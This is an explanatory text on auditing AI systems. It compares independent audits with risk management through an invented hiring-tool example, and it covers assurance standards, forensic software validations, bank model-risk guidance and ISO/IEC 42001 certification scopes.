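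The two positions are compatible, and auditors can settle much of the remaining disagreement by considering what access each criterion requires. For the age criterion, the auditor needs to run the system on a complete set of applications, and inspecting the model's weights would add little. A criterion about the make-up of the training data would require access to that data. A claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability is much harder to support with queries alone, because failing to find the ability is weak evidence that it is absent. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because readers need this information to interpret the result.

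The IAASB does not classify access to models, but it suggests that the auditor ask the client to agree to provide all relevant records and unrestricted access to staff. If the auditor then cannot get enough evidence, they have to reflect that in their conclusion.

### Which failings are material

Almost every audit finds errors or omissions. Under ISAE 3000, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the intended users. Two mistyped dates of birth among 24,400 applications would not change the bank's decision, but the 400 missing applications could, because they move the result across the limit.

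Other cases need more judgement. Suppose a second criterion requires someone outside the development team to review every release, and the records show 11 reviews for 12 releases. If the unreviewed release corrected a spelling mistake on a screen, the auditor would probably treat the lapse as immaterial. If it changed how the system weighs income, the lapse could matter a great deal. The IAASB gives a similar example, in which a company complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks one, and the auditor must judge how significant that provision is. The auditor also considers how many people a failing affects, whether it was deliberate, and whether small failings are material when combined.

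Materiality depends on the needs of the intended users as a group. If the bank is the only intended user, a problem that costs applicants money but does not affect the bank's decision could be considered immaterial. In a risk management framework, the maker decides whose losses count, while in an audit this depends largely on the choice of intended users and criteria, and the report at least identifies the criteria.

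### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors don't check everything, so they may give an inappropriate conclusion on information that is materially wrong. Accountants call the chance of this "engagement risk". It depends on how prone the subject is to error, how well the company's own controls catch errors, and how likely the auditor's procedures are to miss the rest. The auditor directly influences only the last factor.

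In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, but still enough to raise users' confidence by a clearly meaningful amount. The IAASB does not put percentages on either level, and limited assurance in particular covers a wide range.

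For limited assurance on the credit-scoring system, the auditor might interview the engineers, read the test report and check whether the approval rates are plausible compared with last year's. An auditor doing only this could easily overlook the missing 400. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to examine the maker's controls over its test data and would probably trace a sample of applications back to the lender. The criteria and the materiality threshold are the same at both levels.

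The wording of the auditor's conclusion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the system meets the criteria "in all material respects". With limited assurance, the auditor writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise, and the report must state that the assurance is substantially lower. A client cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance merely because evidence for the higher level is missing. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier developers are a separate scale.

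### The conclusion and the report

An auditor who finds no material problem gives an unmodified conclusion. Otherwise the conclusion depends on whether the problem is a failing or a lack of evidence, and on how far its effects spread.

| What the auditor finds | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No material failing | Unmodified | The gap is 4 points on the complete test set |
| A material failing with contained effects | Qualified: the criteria are met "except for" this matter | One important release had no review |
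| Material failings with pervasive effects | Adverse | The gap is 7.5 points and most releases had no review |
| Missing evidence with contained possible effects | Qualified | The maker lost the records of one review |
| Missing evidence with pervasive possible effects | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion | The maker refuses to hand over the raw scores |

The auditor may also withdraw where the law allows. A maker that hears about a 7.5-point gap will probably want to correct its figures or retrain the model before the report comes out.

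An audit's conclusion can be about the system itself or about a statement the maker has made about the system, and readers should check which. If the maker openly states that the gap is 7.5 points and breaches the criterion, that statement is accurate, and an auditor asked only about the statement could endorse it. The bank might see a clean opinion and miss that the system had failed.

Under ISAE 3000, the written report summarises the work and identifies the criteria, the level of assurance and any significant limits on what the auditor could measure. An auditor may use a symbol such as a badge only if the written report is readily available with it. In the criterion audit, the published report also shows whether the system met each criterion, and the maker may review the draft only for factual errors and significant omissions. A certificate then records the overall outcome. Lam and colleagues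 warn that AI auditing had no widely accepted set of conclusions like the one accountants use, so readers may struggle to interpret even a simple "pass".

Any conclusion is also limited in time. An auditor who finds that the maker reviewed its releases in 2025 offers no opinion on whether it will do so in 2026. An audit of version 3.2 of the system doesn't cover version 3.3, which may behave differently.

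### A prototype for third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) introduces a procedure that covers a system from the first idea to monitoring after release. The paper uses "assurance" for continuing evaluation meant to improve the system, and associates "audit" with a later, more punitive check. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

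The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities should do at each stage. An interview protocol lists questions for each group. The assessor uses a maturity matrix to grade both the process and its outcomes on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template to turn the grades into a report with recommendations. The system then gets one of four overall grades. The lowest, similar to an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, means the assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system.

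Two of the researchers applied the prototype to a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed four people at the firm, seven at the agency, and six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The interviews revealed problems that a test of the models would probably have missed. Leaders at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool despite little evidence that it was feasible. One project team had not adequately consulted the intended users at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, an end-user wanted to know how the housing tool affected people but had no way to find out.

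The experts mostly found the procedure comprehensive and easy to learn. One considered it too high-level, another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is early evidence. They used the first pilot to develop the matrix, so it was not an independent test of it. They did not collect the system's data, performance results or documentation in either pilot, so they tried out the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. They also did not measure whether any system improved. Their definition of "third party" is loose enough to include a colleague from another department, since it requires only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

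The matrix shows how hard it is to write criteria that suit every system. On organisational fit, a system is graded "basic" if it somewhat fits the business model and "intermediate" if it mostly fits. Two assessors could easily disagree about which grade applies, and three of the experts expected errors from sources such as inconsistent judgement between professionals. A firm could still learn a lot from the assessor's reasons, but the grades would be less useful to a bank comparing two suppliers.

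### Audits that satisfied a standard and missed its purpose

Forensic science provides the best evidence of what loose criteria permit. Probabilistic genotyping software helps analysts interpret samples that may contain DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if the suspect did not. One such program, STRmix, had contributed to more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025, according to its developers.

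A laboratory has to validate the software before using it in casework. The US standard for this is ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. In one federal case, the judge counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines all five validation reports the researchers could find in a public repository, more than 280 pages from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. The paper treats these validations as audits, although they are not independent, because the laboratories were checking software they intended to use themselves. The researchers extracted every "shall" requirement in ASB 018 that applied to the laboratories and read each one as permissively as its wording allowed. They then compared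 the reports with the goals they inferred from the standard and its factsheet.

All five reports could pass as compliant even though they fell short of the goals. The software's result depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample. Two laboratories tested the software with the true number, which analysts don't have in real cases. When New York's laboratory used analysts' own estimates, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to evaluate user inputs, but it does not require them to measure how the inputs affect accuracy.

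The laboratories also often failed to define acceptable performance in advance. In Maryland's tests, up to 1.3% of results were false positives and up to 16% were false negatives, but the laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected. ASB 018 calls for "sufficient" studies without defining the word. To check whether repeated runs gave similar results, Maryland used one sample and New York used eight. Most importantly, the standard is meant to establish which kinds of sample a laboratory can rely on the software to analyze, but none of the five reports used the observed failures to set such a limit.

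The study has limits. The researchers read the standard permissively, which shows what its text allows, but a strict accreditor might have rejected some of the reports. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance. The five reports came from a voluntary repository and may not be typical of the roughly 100 that the researchers estimate exist. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence. These limits don't much weaken the central finding, which concerns the standard's wording. If reports written before a standard existed can satisfy it, laboratories may not have to change anything to comply.

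The American National Standards Institute approved ASB 018 under rules that require openness, balance and consensus, so an auditor working under ISAE 3000 would normally presume that its criteria are suitable. However, a conclusion of conformity shows only that the system or organisation met the criteria as written. If they require a laboratory to "consider" a source of error, even an honest and competent auditor can confirm only that the laboratory considered it.

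More prescriptive standards would fix some of this but have drawbacks. A fixed error threshold could be wrong for a laboratory that handles unusually difficult samples, and flexible wording often makes a standard acceptable to the people who have to use it. Jin and colleagues suggest specifying who must do what, the minimum work and the intermediate steps, and involving people such as defence lawyers in the drafting. A standard could let each laboratory choose its own threshold but require it to state the threshold before testing and restrict its use of the software wherever the results miss it. A laboratory could still decide that a false negative rate of 16% is acceptable, but it would have to put that decision in writing, which would allow a defence lawyer to question it.

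## The same hiring tool under risk management and under audit

The same test result can lead a company to accept a risk, one auditor to report a failure and another to report conformity. In the invented example below, all three outcomes come from the same 700 job applications.

A staffing company uses a software tool to screen applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs at its client firms. Over six months, 400 men and 300 women apply. The tool advances 120 of the men (30%) and 66 of the women (22%) to an interview with a recruiter.

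### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate:

> Impact ratio = 22% ÷ 30% = 0.73

Women who applied were therefore about three-quarters as likely as men to get an interview. The ratio alone doesn't explain the gap. The women in this pool may have had less relevant experience, or the tool may have scored them lower for something irrelevant to the job.

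For decades, US employers compared the ratio with four-fifths, or 0.80. This rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treated a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact", and the employer then had to validate the procedure by showing that it was job-related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines defined a selection procedure broadly enough to include AI screening tools (National Law Review, 2026). A ratio of 0.73 called for further inquiry but did not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. The staffing company's tool would have reached 0.80 if it had advanced 72 women, six more than it did.

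The federal government is now abandoning the four-fifths rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026, and the rescission covers the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

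Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The statute itself establishes that liability, and the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) pointed out before the vote that private plaintiffs and state agencies could keep enforcing it.

An auditor can still use 0.80 as a criterion if a contract or another law sets it, but the criterion should state the number instead of referring to the guidelines. One of Lam and colleagues' criteria for audits of hiring tools requires calculations of statistical significance to satisfy the Uniform Guidelines. An auditor who uses that criterion now has to specify the 1978 text or find a replacement.

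### How much of the gap could be chance

Even a tool that advanced men and women at the same rate in the long run would show some gap in most samples. The standard error measures how large such gaps typically are. The tool advanced 186 of all 700 applicants, or 26.6%, so:

> Standard error = √(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/400 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.034

The gap of 0.08 is about 2.4 standard errors. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2% of samples of this size. By convention, statisticians call a gap of more than about two standard errors statistically significant.

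The impact ratio measures the relative size of a gap, while the significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. They can point in opposite directions:

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 120 of 400 | 66 of 300 | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| 12,000 of 40,000 | 8,700 of 30,000 | 0.97 | 2.9 |

With 100 applicants, the ratio is well below 0.80, but chance could easily account for it. With 70,000, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the women's rate is only one percentage point lower. An auditor who looked only at the ratio could raise a false alarm in a small firm, and one who looked only at statistical significance could treat a trivial difference as serious in a large one.

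The staffing company's 700 applications also leave some doubt about whether the tool's long-run ratio is below the 0.80 threshold. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.95, so chance can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the groups. But if the long-run ratio were exactly 0.80, samples like this one would still show 0.73 or less about a quarter of the time. The parties can avoid this problem by applying the criterion only to the people who actually applied, whose observed ratio was 0.73.

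### Three results from one figure

The company's risk manager enters the risk in the register as "a discrimination claim over the lower rate for women". The manager rates its likelihood at 3 and its severity at 4, for a score of 12. The company's limit is 15, so the head of recruitment accepts the risk and signs for it. The maker of the credit-scoring system treats every risk scoring 10 or more, so it would have had to act on the same score.

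The wording of the entry also affects the score. If the manager had written "the tool advances women at a lower rate than men", the likelihood would have been 5, because this has already happened. With the same severity, the score would have been 20, well over the limit. The manager may have chosen the original wording innocently, since a risk manager's job is largely to protect the company from claims.

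The company's contract with one client, a hospital group, requires an independent audit. The criterion is an impact ratio of at least 0.80 on the last six months of applications. The auditor recalculates the ratio, gets 0.73 and reports a failure. Neither the company's limit of 15 nor the cost of fixing the tool affects this conclusion. The hospital group can now suspend the contract or demand a correction.

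Another client, a supermarket chain, requires only that the company calculate the ratio correctly and publish it, a requirement similar to New York City's Local Law 144. The chain's auditor recalculates the ratio, confirms that it matches the 0.73 on the company's website, and reports conformity. The auditor would also have reported conformity if the correct and published ratio had been 0.40.

These results don't contradict one another, because each is about a different question. However, the company could truthfully advertise that its tool "passed an independent audit", and a job applicant who read this would probably think the tool treats women and men about equally.

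The supermarket's audit is still useful, because a company's choices about whom and what to count can raise the ratio. If 30 women and no men had given up partway through the tool's online test, and the company had left them out, the women's rate would be 66 out of 270, or 24.4%, and the ratio would rise to 0.81. The company could also have counted job offers instead of interviews. If 24 of the 400 men and 15 of the 300 women got jobs, the ratio would be 5% ÷ 6% = 0.83, but this figure would reflect the recruiters' later decisions as well as the tool's effect.

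Either choice would turn a failure into a pass under the hospital group's criterion. Lam and colleagues compare such decisions to the "choice moments" of qualitative research. Under their criteria, the company must justify which outcome it counts as positive, and the auditor judges whether, for example, interview rates or hiring rates suit the tool better. "Correctly calculated" is therefore too vague a criterion on its own, and the supermarket's contract should also define who counts as an applicant and what counts as selection.

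### Risk management and audit compared

The table sets the usual form of risk management beside an independent audit, with details from the staffing company where they help.

| | Risk management | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs it | The company's staff, sometimes with hired consultants | An outside auditor with no conflict of interest |
| For whom | The company's managers and board | Clients, regulators and others who can't examine the tool themselves |
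| Who sets the threshold | The company, within the law (a score of 15) | A law, standard or contract (a ratio of 0.80) |
| Form of the output | A register of rated risks, treatments and accepted residual risks | A conclusion on whether the tool meets the criteria |
| Timing | Continuous, from design until the company retires the tool | A stated version and period, with repeats at intervals |
| What outsiders see | Often nothing | At least the criteria and the conclusion, though perhaps only the intended users see them |
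| Who answers for errors | The manager who accepted the risk answers to the board, and the company answers to applicants and courts | The auditor answers for the conclusion, and the company still answers for the tool |

The difference in disclosure is partly deliberate. The National Law Review article recommends that employers analyse their workforce data through lawyers, under attorney-client privilege, because the other side in a lawsuit may otherwise be able to obtain a candid self-assessment. This is sensible for the company, but it means that rejected women, who have the most use for the 0.73 figure, may never see it. Secrecy also has a benefit outside court, because engineers will probably describe a tool's faults more frankly in a document that no outsider will read.

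Lam and colleagues warn that without standard practices, auditors may face liability for false assurance. If the hospital group's auditor had overlooked the 30 missing women and reported a pass, the group might have a claim against the auditor. A manager who rates a likelihood at 3 when the evidence supports 5 has made an equally serious mistake, but the hospital group would probably never learn of it.

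The company may help set the threshold for its own audit, since it negotiates the contract with the hospital group and could push for 0.70 instead of 0.80. But the hospital group has to agree, and the company can't lower the figure after seeing the results.

### Whether a determinate outcome makes an audit

The hospital group's case supports Lam and colleagues' argument that an external audit needs a determinate outcome, whereas a risk assessment is open-ended. A finding that the tool failed gives the client a clear reason to use its contractual rights.

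The other two outcomes fit less well. The company's risk process also ended in a yes or no, because 12 is below 15 and the head of recruitment accepted the risk. The supermarket's auditor reached a definite conclusion, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use the tool. The supermarket still has to choose its own threshold for the 0.73, much as it would with a risk assessment. Lam and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in New York City's law, which doesn't require a tool to pass its audit.

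An audit that others can rely on therefore needs a determinate outcome, but that isn't enough to distinguish it from risk management. It also matters who chose the criterion and whether the person applying it is free of the company's control. If the staffing company's own analysts applied the 0.80 criterion, the result would be just as determinate, but the hospital group would be relying on the company's word. If an outside specialist instead spent a month with the tool and delivered a ranked list of 15 weaknesses, the work would be independent but open-ended, and the hospital group couldn't use it to enforce the contract. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also combines features of audit and risk management, because an independent auditor reaches a determinate conclusion about how a company manages its risks.

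### Internal audit and the three lines model

The most common mixed case is internal audit. Many large organisations divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020 from the older "three lines of defence". At the staffing company, the first line would be the product team, which runs the screening tool and manages its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance specialists would form the second line, advising the product team, monitoring its work and challenging its ratings. Internal auditors would be the third line. They examine the work of both groups and report to the board, so the managers they audit can't suppress their findings. External auditors are outside all three lines.

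Suppose the company's policy requires written evidence for every rating in the risk register. An internal auditor checks the likelihood rating of 3 for a discrimination claim, finds no evidence on file and reports a nonconformity. This is a full audit, with a criterion, evidence and a conclusion. It gives the board useful assurance, because the directors did not rate the risk and need someone other than the managers to check it. It gives the hospital group very little, because the auditor works for the company and the board decides who reads the report.

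*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out a procedure for internal audits of AI systems before release. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm, then identify the people who build it and the people it affects. They collect documents, such as descriptions of the training data, and test the system. In the final stage, they weigh the results against the company's ethical principles and draw up a plan to reduce the remaining risks.

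The procedure includes failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a system could fail and rates them by factors such as likelihood and severity. The auditors therefore produce something close to a risk register before reaching a judgement. They use the company's principles as their criteria, which is a weakness if those principles are as vague as "treat every applicant fairly".

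An internal audit of this kind has two main advantages over an outside one. The auditors can examine early designs and test results that outsiders rarely see, and they can raise a problem before any applicant has used the tool. But they share an employer with the people they audit, and the company can release the tool despite their objections.

### Model validation in US banks

US banks were checking their models long before most companies began checking AI. Discussions of AI auditing often cite SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's April 2011 guidance on model risk. Lam and colleagues class evaluations under SR 11-7 as self-assessment, because the bank evaluates its own models or hires someone to do so without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

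The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a supervisory letter known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. If a bank used a credit-scoring model, its validators would assess conceptual soundness by examining the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. They would use outcomes analysis to compare the model's predictions with borrowers' repayments, and ongoing monitoring to check whether the model still worked as the bank's customers or the economy changed. Validation generally comes before first use, but the regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify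 using a model earlier, with extra controls.

Validators should also provide "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the related policies. They generally don't repeat the validation. This division of roles among developers, validators and internal auditors resembles the three lines model.

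A model could pass validation and still treat people unfairly. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a validator could approve a model that predicts repayment accurately overall but scores some creditworthy applicants too low, as long as the bank loses little by it. A validator could approve a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.73 on the same grounds. Anti-discrimination law still applies to the bank, but a validator working only from the guidance might not calculate the ratio.

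The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", so an internal auditor has to audit against the bank's own policies instead. A bank that departs from the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

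The regulators have loosened their approach to independence too. The 2011 guidance detailed validators' reporting lines, pay and authority, and the 2026 text gives these less emphasis, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve and the other regulators now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. This is reasonable for a bank where only a handful of people understand its models, but rigour is much harder to verify than structure. An internal auditor can confirm from an organisation chart that a validator doesn't report to the developer, but judging whether the validator asked hard enough questions takes expertise close to the validator's own.

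The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The guidance covers a conventional statistical credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that interviews loan applicants. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds.

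When a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its code, data or methods secret, the regulators still recommend that the bank validate the model by learning about its design and development data and monitoring its results. An independent audit of the vendor could supply some of the evidence, but the bank would need to check how the model performs on its own customers.

### How each activity feeds the other

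Suppose the staffing company's risk team investigates the gap, finds that the tool deducts points for breaks in employment, which are more common among the women in this pool, and records this cause in the register. If the hospital group's auditor can read that entry, they know to test the deduction and check whether the company can justify it. Without the entry, the auditor might report the ratio of 0.73 and never learn why it was low. Under Lam and colleagues' criteria, auditors can also interview the people who wrote a risk assessment to see whether they understand the risks they listed.

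The audit in turn gives the risk team better evidence. Once the hospital group knows that the tool failed, a claim is more likely, so the risk manager raises the likelihood from 3 to 4. The score rises to 16, over the company's limit of 15, so under its own rules the company now has to treat the risk. Its engineers remove the deduction and rerun the tool on the same applications. The tool now advances 124 men (31%) and 84 women (28%), for a ratio of 0.90.

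The engineers can do this only if someone has the power to order it. Lam and colleagues therefore require evidence that whoever is accountable for the risk of bias can influence changes to the product.

If the company dropped its risk management and relied on the audit, it would have a reason to fix the ratio but little reason to look for the cause. Suppose the tool also gives bonus points for a forklift licence, and that removing the bonus would mean ten fewer men got interviews, with no change to any woman's result. The tool would then advance 110 of 400 men, or 27.5%, and the ratio would be 22% ÷ 27.5% = 0.80. The company would pass the audit without interviewing any more women. The audit also wouldn't give it a reason to check whether deaf applicants can complete the online test, because the audit criterion covers only men and women.

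If the company dropped the audit instead, the risk team might well find both the employment-break deduction and the problem with the online test. But the company could still accept both risks at a score of 12, and the hospital group would have no independent evidence that the tool was treating applicants unfairly.

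## Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A bank buying a credit-scoring system could ask the maker for a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard that allows certification. The certificate would mean that an outside auditor had checked the maker's AI management system, which is its policies, responsibilities and processes for working with AI. Risk management is a large part of that system, so the auditor uses the maker's risk register as evidence to judge how the maker manages risk. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio for the credit scores.

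ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It has the same clause structure as the management system standards for quality, security and privacy. In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025) points out that a company certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can reuse its work on risk assessment, internal audit and incident response. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, a US certification body that sells these audits.

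### What the organisation has to do

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The right-hand column gives evidence the maker of the credit-scoring system might show an auditor.

| Clause | What the organisation does | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Works out its role, who has a stake in its AI, and the scope of the management system | A written scope that names the credit-scoring system |
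| 5. Leadership | Adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities | A signed policy and a list of who decides what |
| 6. Planning | Assesses and treats risks, assesses impacts on people, sets objectives | The risk register and a target for the age gap |
| 7. Support | Provides resources, competent staff and documentation | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carries out the planned assessments and treatments | A new assessment after each major model change |
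| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitors results, audits itself, has top management review the system | Internal audit reports and minutes |
| 10. Improvement | Corrects nonconformities and removes their causes | A log of corrective actions |

The maker's risk register would cover much of clause 6. Schellman lists three duties in that clause: AI risk assessment, AI impact assessment and AI risk treatment. ISO defines an impact assessment as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. The assessment covers harm to applicants that a maker using ISO 31000 alone might overlook. The maker of the credit-scoring system would have to document what happens to a 64-year-old refused a loan because of a faulty score, and consider this in its risk assessment.

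The maker still decides how much risk is acceptable. Under clause 6.1.3, designated managers approve the treatment plan and the residual risks, according to *AI risk treatment*, a summary by the software vendor Cyberday. An auditor can check that the head of lending products approved the residual score of 8 and had the authority to do so, but cannot record a nonconformity just because the auditor would have insisted on a 6.

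ISO deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes and lets organisations use frameworks they already know. A company can therefore use NIST's framework to manage risk, and NIST has published a table matching the framework's subcategories to the clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can then certify the company's work, although the certificate will be for ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the NIST framework.

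Clause 9 requires the maker to audit its own management system, and the certification auditor reviews the results. Suppose the maker's internal auditor reported in March that several likelihood ratings had no supporting evidence. In the autumn, the certification auditor would read that report and ask how the maker responded. Adding the missing evidence would be only a correction. ISO defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a nonconformity to prevent it from recurring, so the auditor would also ask why staff had entered ratings without evidence.

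### Controls and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure, such as a data check or an approval step, that maintains or modifies a risk. Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives. The controls cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing them.

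Sigman describes compliance with all 38 as a certification requirement, which overstates it. ISO notes that an organisation may not need every control in Annex A and can add its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one. The maker's statement might contain entries like these:

| Control | Included? | Maker's justification | What the auditor might ask |
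|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Yes | Wrong repayment records distort scores | When did you last check the records, and what did you find? |
| Event logs | Yes | Needed to investigate complaints | Can you show me the log for this application? |
| A way for outsiders to report harm | No | The bank deals with applicants | How would you learn of a fault that affects customers of several banks? |

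The third justification is weak. If the risk register includes unfair scores for older applicants, applicants' complaints are one of the few ways to discover them after release, so an auditor could reasonably report the exclusion as a nonconformity. Another auditor might accept the exclusion if the bank passes complaints on every month.

The statement of applicability therefore contains much more information about a company's safeguards than the certificate does. But a certificate only has to identify the version of the statement, and the certification body treats most other information about its client as confidential, so the bank would have to ask the maker for the statement.

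### Scope and the wording of certificates

An organisation chooses the boundaries of its management system. If the organisation is part of a larger entity, "organization" in the standard means only the part within the scope, and "top management" means the people who direct that part. The maker could certify a management system that covers only the 12 people who run its customer-service chatbot. The head of the chatbot team could meet the leadership requirements without the board's involvement, and the certificate would still carry the maker's name. A bank that didn't read the scope might think the certificate covered the credit-scoring system.

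Certification bodies have to prevent some kinds of selective scoping. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces many of the rules they work under. The scope has to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the risk assessment has to cover connections to anything outside it, such as shared databases or outsourced work. The maker could leave the credit-scoring system out of the scope altogether, but if it included the system, it could not ignore the risks in training data that another department supplies.

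Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, has a certificate with a fairly broad scope. The certification body A-LIGN (2025) confirmed on 21 October 2025 that the company "has a Management System according to ISO/IEC 42001" for all AI-based automation products, platforms and solutions it delivers to customers. The certificate names AI agents, the company's own models, and large language models it uses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

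The object of that sentence is the management system. A-LIGN makes no statement about how often the agents make mistakes. For the outside language models, the certificate concerns how Automation Anywhere manages their use, since the company doesn't control how their developers train them. The words "delivered to" customers also matter. If Automation Anywhere used AI to screen its own job applicants, that use would appear to fall outside the scope. The certificate refers readers to a statement of applicability for the controls. (It also misprints the number of the standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, as "170201-1".)

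The Danish company Auditdata has a certificate to the same standard with almost the opposite scope, covering its use of AI to support software development, operations, consulting and internal processes. A customer who wants to know about AI features in Auditdata's products learns mainly that the company manages the AI it uses to build and improve those products.

Large companies often certify selected products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certification in November 2024 that covered four named services. IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). For information security, Bureau Veritas (2026) certified an IBM management system that supports the company's software, infrastructure, consulting, research and internal IT worldwide. Either certificate allows IBM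 to be called "ISO-certified", but the AI certificate covers a much smaller part of the company.

Certified companies may not refer to their certificate in a way that implies a product is certified. Their announcements sometimes come close to breaking this rule. Microsoft wrote that its certification demonstrates that its Azure AI Foundry models and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party", which is hard to reconcile with the rule. In IBM's announcement, an executive calls Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar", although IBM correctly says on the same page that the certification is for the management system. ServiceNow, a business software company, was more careful and added a footnote saying that its certification covers only the management system that supports its AI.

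Among frontier developers, Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate from Schellman in January 2025. It fairly described the certificate as independent validation that it had a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". It also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as part of the framework. Certification would show only that Anthropic had processes for testing and monitoring, though readers could take this wording to mean that Schellman had verified how Claude behaves. An Anthropic help article about commercial products lists the certificate and sends users of consumer products elsewhere, so those users would need to check the certificate's scope to know whether it covers the products they use. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists security and privacy frameworks but not ISO/IEC 42001.

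### The certification cycle

The maker first applies to a certification body, describing the scope it wants, the work it outsources, and any consultants who helped build its management system. The certification body then decides whether it has the expertise and independence to take the job.

Before the audit, the certification body also asks whether the maker will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the auditors need the material to do an adequate audit, the audit cannot go ahead until the maker arranges access. This gives auditors some leverage, but they must judge how much access is adequate. An auditor who is checking whether the maker follows its testing procedure may not need access to the model.

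The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the documents and judges whether the maker is ready, which typically takes one or two days, according to Sigman. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and collects evidence that they follow the documented processes, usually over one to three weeks. The certification body can do parts of the audit remotely if it has analysed the risks of doing so.

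Suppose the maker's policy requires an impact assessment before every release, and the auditor samples five releases. If one has no assessment, the auditor would probably report a minor nonconformity. If none of the five has one, the maker isn't following its policy, and the nonconformity is major because it affects whether the management system can achieve its intended results. Before certifying the maker, the certification body has to verify that the maker has corrected any major nonconformity and accept its plan for correcting minor ones. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body has to add the time auditors need for this to the normal audit time.

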